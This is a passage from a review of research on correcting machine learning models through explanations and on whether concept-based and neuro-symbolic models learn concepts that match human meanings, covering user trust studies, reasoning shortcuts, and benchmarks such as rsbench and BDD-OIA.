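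Popordanoska and colleagues concede that global rules take more effort to read than local explanations and may be too rough a summary. They suggest using the rules alongside local explanations, for instance at regular intervals or when the program's own questions no longer improve the model.

### Effects on the people who give feedback

Correcting a model could also make people trust it too little. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan showed 153 people the results of a simulated face detector, which made 18 mistakes in 90 images. Some participants only said whether each result was right, while others also corrected the boxes around the faces, believing the system would learn from this. Those who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate, whether its accuracy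 rose, fell or stayed the same. The researchers suspect that fixing a mistake makes it easier to remember.

These participants corrected only the system's answers, not its reasons. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, that came closer to XIL. Some participants changed the list of words shown as a text classifier's reasons. This affected neither their trust in the classifier nor their estimates of its accuracy. All groups thought the classifier was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80%, so the danger here was too much confidence in it.

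The 2026 paper also extends the face experiment, with 107 people and some of the original data. According to its abstract, feedback lowered trust, but the detailed results show no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy. The only effect was that people who corrected the boxes had a worse impression of how the system changed over time. The authors think corrections do less harm when they are partly a matter of opinion, as with the choice of words. But the face and text experiments differed in other ways too, so this remains a hypothesis.

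People's early impressions of a model could also affect their later corrections. Pesenti, Tentori, Teso and colleagues tested this in two studies with 713 people in total, reported in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025). Participants saw blurred photographs of faces, each with a box that supposedly showed what an image classifier had relied on. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first study, the errors came mostly early, mostly late or evenly through one session. In the second, the classifier seemed to improve, get worse or stay the same between two sessions.

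The order of the errors made little difference. In the first study, when the classifier's box was in the wrong place, participants' own boxes covered 70% of the face if most errors came late and 67% if they were evenly spread. Participants who saw more errors early were slightly less inclined to accept wrong boxes on difficult images, but this effect did not appear between sessions. Participants' stated trust did not depend on the order in either study.

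Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious obstacle to XIL, which is reasonable for short tasks like these. Their results also show that real feedback can be far from the perfect corrections used in earlier simulations. In the first study, participants covered only 69% of the face when the classifier's box was wrong, although the blur and time limit were meant to make the task hard.

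### When the explanation itself is poor

XIL also assumes that explanations describe the model accurately. Correcting an explanation achieves little if LIME highlights a ruler that the classifier did not use, and a person cannot correct the classifier's use of a ruler that LIME misses. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) propose in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* that a model should withhold any prediction it cannot explain well and leave the decision to a person.

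Their method, REX, trains a second classifier to score explanations. The classifier learns from people's judgements and two automatic measures, faithfulness and stability. Faithfulness measures whether the highlighted features drove the prediction, and stability measures whether the explanation tool gives similar explanations for the same prediction. If the score is below a chosen threshold, the user gets neither the prediction nor the explanation. A higher threshold filters out more bad explanations but leaves more decisions to people.

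On five datasets with simulated human judgements, REX separated good explanations from bad ones better than four alternatives, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.67 and 0.99. One alternative, which withheld the model's least confident predictions, scored only 0.24 on a dataset about sleep. That is far worse than guessing, so the model's most confident predictions there tended to have the worst explanations. The researchers also collected five human ratings for each of 1,050 explanations to test the method on real judgements. REX could keep misleading explanations away from people trying to correct a model, though it does not repair the model itself.

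### Correcting parts instead of pixels

Marking pixels is slow, and a mask drawn for one image rarely fits the next. In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022), Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, including Teso and Passerini, let people correct a whole visual feature at once. They work with part-prototype networks, which compare regions of an image with prototypes, stored examples of parts such as a bird's head or wing. The network scores each class by adding up the matches, each multiplied by a weight. If every training picture of one species has a blue square in it, the square can become a prototype.

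Their method, ProtoPDebug, shows the user each prototype with the training images that match it best. The user can forbid a prototype for one class or all classes, or mark it as worth keeping. ProtoPDebug then retrains the network with two extra loss terms. One penalises prototypes that resemble a forbidden part, which also stops the network from learning the same confounder again. The other rewards the network for keeping the prototypes the user marked as worth keeping.

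One judgement about the blue square therefore applies to every image that contains it. In experiments on artificial and real data, Bontempelli and colleagues report better results than existing correction methods, with far less work for the annotator. But the user has to understand what each prototype stands for. If a prototype looks like a wing but responds to the sky behind it, the user may keep the feature that needs correcting.

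## Whether a model's concepts mean what people mean

Suppose a concept-based model classifies a mole as dangerous, with "ragged border" as the reason. This helps a doctor only if the model's value for "ragged border" rises when the border is ragged and not, say, when there is a ruler in the picture. Otherwise the doctor sees a plausible reason for a decision that may be based on the ruler, which a heat map would at least have highlighted. Teso, Marconato and Passerini have studied how to define this match between a model's concepts and a person's, and why training often fails to produce it.

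### GlanceNets and concept leakage

The standard design is the concept bottleneck model, in which a neural network computes a value for each concept and a weighted sum of these values gives the label. People label the concepts in the training images, but in 2021 Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed that this isn't enough to make the model's concepts match what people mean. They trained a model to recognise only the handwritten digits 4 and 5, then used its two concept values to sort all the other digits into even and odd. This worked better than guessing, although the values should have been useless for the task. The problem is called concept leakage, and it occurs when a concept carries information about something unrelated to its name.

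In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) start from the factors that produce an image, such as an object's shape, size and position, and assume that people understand some of them. A model's concepts are aligned with these factors if each concept depends on only one factor and its value always rises or always falls as that factor increases.

A GlanceNet compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Some of the numbers are concepts, which it learns partly from human labels. The others hold whatever else it needs to rebuild the image, and the classifier doesn't use them. The authors attribute leakage to images unlike those the model learned from, so a GlanceNet also checks for them. It rejects an image if the concept values are far from those typical of every known class, or if the rebuilt image differs too much from the original. The thresholds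 let through about 95% of the training images.

Marconato and colleagues repeated the test with the digits 4 and 5. They measured leakage as 2 × |accuracy − 0.5|, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The bottleneck model leaked about 28% (64% accuracy) and the GlanceNet about 2%. But a GlanceNet without the rejection step leaked about 30%, so the improvement came entirely from rejection. The full model rejected about 85% of the test images, and they gave each rejected image a random label, which keeps measured leakage low by design. The concepts still contained the extra information, and rejection does not prevent leakage on familiar images.

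The alignment results are more direct evidence about the concepts. The team compared the two designs on three image collections, with concept labels for between 1% and 100% of the training images. GlanceNets were better aligned in 13 of 15 comparisons and about equally accurate in 14. With labels for only 1% of the images, neither design aligned well on photographs of celebrities, the hardest of the three collections.

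### Alignment with a particular person

People differ in the concepts they use. The word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to the patient. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) therefore defines alignment relative to a particular person, using a game in which that person tries to name the model's internal values.

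The person has a set of knobs, one for each of their own concepts, and can watch the model's values. Turning the "size" knob changes an object's size and nothing else. If one value responds in a way that is easy to follow, and the other knobs don't affect it, the person can name it "size". In symbols, each value Mⱼ that the person should understand must have the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(G, Nⱼ)

where G is a single human concept, Nⱼ is random noise, and μⱼ is a function that, on average, only rises or only falls as G increases.

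The definition is causal because it involves changing a property of the world, not just observing it. Suppose that in the training photographs all the large objects, and only those, are red. A value that responds to redness will match the labels for "large" perfectly, and the mistake will show only when size and color no longer go together, as in a photograph of a large blue object.

Alignment is stricter than disentanglement, a common goal in this field, which only requires each value to depend on a single factor. A value that depended on temperature alone would be disentangled even if it were 7 at 10 degrees, 2 at 20 degrees and 9 at 30 degrees, but nobody could read it as a temperature. The paper also extends the definition to groups of concepts, such as the two coordinates of a position, and to concepts that affect each other. For example, heating metal changes its colour, so changing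 the temperature should change the model's values for both.

Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned concepts cannot leak information. If a model can tell cats from dogs using only "has fur" and "has a tail", for example, those concepts must contain something else. Their account also covers familiar images, which the GlanceNets paper did not. The definition is hard to apply because researchers can change the factors behind an image when a computer generates it, but not when they have only photographs, such as those of moles. For groups of concepts, whether a person can follow the changes is a psychological question, which Marconato and colleagues suggest testing in user studies.

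### Reasoning shortcuts

Researchers often train neuro-symbolic models without concept labels, hoping that the rules connecting concepts to the final label will be enough to fix the concepts' meaning. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) shows that the rules are often not enough, and that the model instead takes a reasoning shortcut, in which it predicts the right labels using the wrong concepts.

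In a small example of the problem, a network reads two images, each of a 0 or a 1, and the label is their XOR, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. The network reads each image separately, so there are four possible ways to map true digits to predicted digits.

| Mapping | 0 becomes | 1 becomes | Fits every XOR label | Fits every sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
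| Flip | 1 | 0 | Yes | No (0 + 0 becomes 2) |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | No | No |

Flipping both digits doesn't change whether they differ, so no number of XOR labels can distinguish the flip from the identity. If the label is the sum and the training data include all pairs, only the identity fits. In general, the number of fitting mappings is the number of functions α for which

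β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination of true concepts g in the training data

where β is the rule that turns concepts into a label. Every fitting mapping other than the identity is a shortcut.

The paper names four causes, all of which appear in this example. The first is the knowledge, because the XOR rule allows the flip and the sum rule doesn't. The second is the data. If the training pairs always contain one 0 and one 1, every sum is 1 and the flip fits again. The third is the training objective, which usually rewards only correct labels. An extra reward for rebuilding the images from the concepts would discourage mappings that merge different digits, but not the flip. The fourth is the architecture. A network that processes both images together can map each pair of digits to any pair, which gives 256 possible mappings. Of these, 16 fit the XOR labels and 4 fit the sums.

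Marconato and colleagues tested three kinds of neuro-symbolic model: one that used the semantic loss; DeepProbLog, which calculates the exact probability of each label under the rules; and Logic Tensor Networks (LTN), which treat truth as a matter of degree. On XOR with three digits, every model learned a shortcut when it read the digits together, but none did when it read them separately. Reading them separately was enough to prevent shortcuts in this task because flipping all three digits changes their XOR.

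Shortcuts are most harmful when the rules change. A self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights can confuse the two and still stop every time. If an ambulance reuses these concepts with a rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency, it may drive at a pedestrian. On BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images, DeepProbLog reached an F1 score of 71% on the permitted actions but only 39% on the 21 concepts that determine them. Like the probabilistic layers that Teso developed with Vergari, DeepProbLog guarantees that its outputs obey the rules, but not that it correctly identifies what is on the road.

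### The price of concept labels

The surest remedy is to have people label the concepts. If the labels cover every concept in every combination, only the correct mapping fits. But BDD-OIA has 16,082 training images, so labelling all 21 concepts would take about 338,000 yes-or-no judgements. Concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score on this task from 39% to 61%, while its action score fell from 71% to 68%. Some of the human labels for left turns were poor.

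Another test, MNIST-EvenOdd, asks for the sum of two handwritten digits, but its training set includes only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. A model that reads 4 as 3 and 8 as 9 still gets the right sum, 12. All three kinds of model had concept scores below 1%, even when they read the digits separately. Concept labels alone raised the score of the model trained with semantic loss to about 22% and barely helped DeepProbLog and LTN. Adding a reward for rebuilding the images and another for using all the digits evenly raised DeepProbLog to 96% and LTN to 99%, but the semantic-loss model only to 47%.

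Training on two tasks can also help. On a small set of digit pairs, all three kinds of model scored at least 98% on concepts when trained to predict both the sum and the product. This approach requires a second task that uses the same concepts but differs enough to rule out the shortcuts.

### Showing which concepts are ambiguous

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) set a more modest goal in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*. A model that cannot tell pedestrians from red lights should at least give both concepts low confidence, so that users can avoid relying on them.

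Many neuro-symbolic models can't do this because they treat the concepts as independent given the image. Take a pair of digits with an XOR of 1. The data allow both (0, 1) and (1, 0), so a model that reflected this ambiguity would give each a probability of one half. Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second digits are 1. To rule out (1, 1) and (0, 0), the model needs pq = 0 and (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0. The only solutions are p = 0 with q = 1, and p = 1 with q = 0, so a model that gives the correct label a probability of 1 must also give one reading of the digits a probability of 1. Setting both p and q to one half gives the correct label a probability of only one half, which training penalises. The 2023 shortcuts paper had already proved that DeepProbLog and the semantic loss cannot represent every mixture of solutions.

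An average of several models can represent such a mixture. BEARS trains a series of concept extractors, each of which maximises

log-probability of the correct label + γ₁ · (difference from the ensemble's average) + γ₂ · (uncertainty about the concepts)

where γ₁ and γ₂ set the importance of the last two terms. One extractor may then see a red light where another sees a pedestrian. Both tell the car to stop, but their average is unsure why.

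The researchers measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. With DeepProbLog on MNIST-Half, a set of sums whose labels fix the meaning of only the digit 0, BEARS reduced the error for concepts from 69% to 37%. On BDD-OIA, the error fell from 84% to 58%. These are large improvements, but with an error of 58%, the model's confidence is still a poor guide. BEARS also increases training time in proportion to the number of extractors, usually five to ten.

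People can also use BEARS's uncertainty estimates to choose which concepts to label. On a task with coloured shapes, DeepProbLog with BEARS reached over 90% concept accuracy after 50 questions, while accuracy levelled off at about 75% when questions were chosen at random or by DeepProbLog's own uncertainty. This brings concept learning close to Teso's interactive work, because it directs a person's limited time to the concepts that most need correction.

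### Counting and testing shortcuts

Researchers can also look for shortcuts before training a model. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, introduced rsbench, which combines test tasks with a program that counts the mappings that fit a task's rules and data. With all combinations of three binary digits in the training data, it finds 6 mappings for AND and 24 for XOR. The 6 for AND are just the possible orders of the three digits. With a single training example, the count for XOR rises to 192. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) takes a related approach and traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. If two concepts can swap places without breaking any constraint, the labels don't determine which is which.

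The suite includes computer-generated traffic scenes, which let the researchers change the rules after training. The table gives F1 scores for five models. The last column shows the scores for a scenario with an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency.

| Model | Actions | Concepts | Actions under the ambulance's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
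| Concept bottleneck model, with some concept labels | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network using CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

All five models did worse under the new rules, as Bortolotti and colleagues expected. The ordinary neural network fell the most, from 0.93 to 0.47. But the CLIP model did best under the new rules despite having the lowest concept score, and the bottleneck model ended with the lowest score for actions despite having the highest concept score. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the bottleneck model's final layer is too simple for the traffic rules and the researchers had to extract the last two models' concepts with a separate tool that can add errors. Even so, the results don't show that a better concept score alone makes a model more reliable in new situations.

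### When the model also learns the rules

Concept bottleneck models have to learn both the concepts and how to predict labels from them. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, show that this creates many more possible errors, which they call joint reasoning shortcuts. For a task that asks whether the sum of two small digits is odd, they count 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones.

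Suppose a model is trained only on pairs with two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. It can replace each even digit with 0 and each odd digit with 1, then subtract the second value from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one.

A bottleneck model trained on these pairs had a label score of 0.99 on new examples of the same kinds but 0.01 on even-odd pairs. Adding labels for all the concepts raised the score on even-odd pairs only to 0.40. That score reached 0.97 when the researchers also trained the final layer directly on the true concepts and labels, but the learned rule still scored only 0.69. Of the less demanding remedies they tried, only contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, clearly helped. It stopped the model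 from merging different concepts but did not give them the right meaning.

Bortolotti and colleagues also prove that if a task has no joint shortcuts in which each input leads to one definite set of concepts, any model that fits the data perfectly has the intended concepts and rules, apart from harmless changes such as renaming. The proof assumes that the image determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that hedging between concepts does not improve the model's fit.

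### Cheaper sources of labels

A vision-language model, a large model trained on images and text, can label the concepts in each picture, which avoids the cost of human labels. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), by Debole, Passerini, Teso and colleagues, tested three existing methods of this kind on three datasets. The generated labels could differ considerably from those of human experts, even when experts had written the concept descriptions. The resulting models often predicted the final label correctly from poor concepts. Even accurate concepts could leak information or mix several properties, so checking accuracy alone would miss some faults.

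Teso and several of the same colleagues have since combined expert labels with a vision-language model. In *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), experts label a small part of the data, and a statistical method extends their labels to images that the vision-language model represents similarly. The resulting concepts were more accurate than those from a vision-language model alone, even when the experts labelled only 1% of the data.

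Andolfi and Giunchiglia's *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) provides the strongest evidence that a few labels can be enough. They use prototypical networks, which classify an image by comparing it with labelled examples of each class. With one labelled image per digit, LTN's concept accuracy on MNIST-EvenOdd rose from 13% to 95%. In the 2023 experiments, concept labels alone had left LTN below 1% on this task, so how a model uses its labels matters as well as how many it has. For BDD-OIA, they labelled 126 images, which took 2,646 judgements instead of 338,000, and again report better concepts than without prototypes.

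The method seriously challenges the view that reliable concepts need expensive labelling. But it assumes that someone can list the concepts in advance and find a correctly labelled example of each. It also needs the network to represent images of the same concept similarly. A single example is therefore more useful for handwritten digits than it would be for "ragged border", which can look quite different from one mole to the next.

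*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview that Teso co-wrote, includes prototypes among the known remedies. But it describes finding remedies that work without significant labelling as an open problem.
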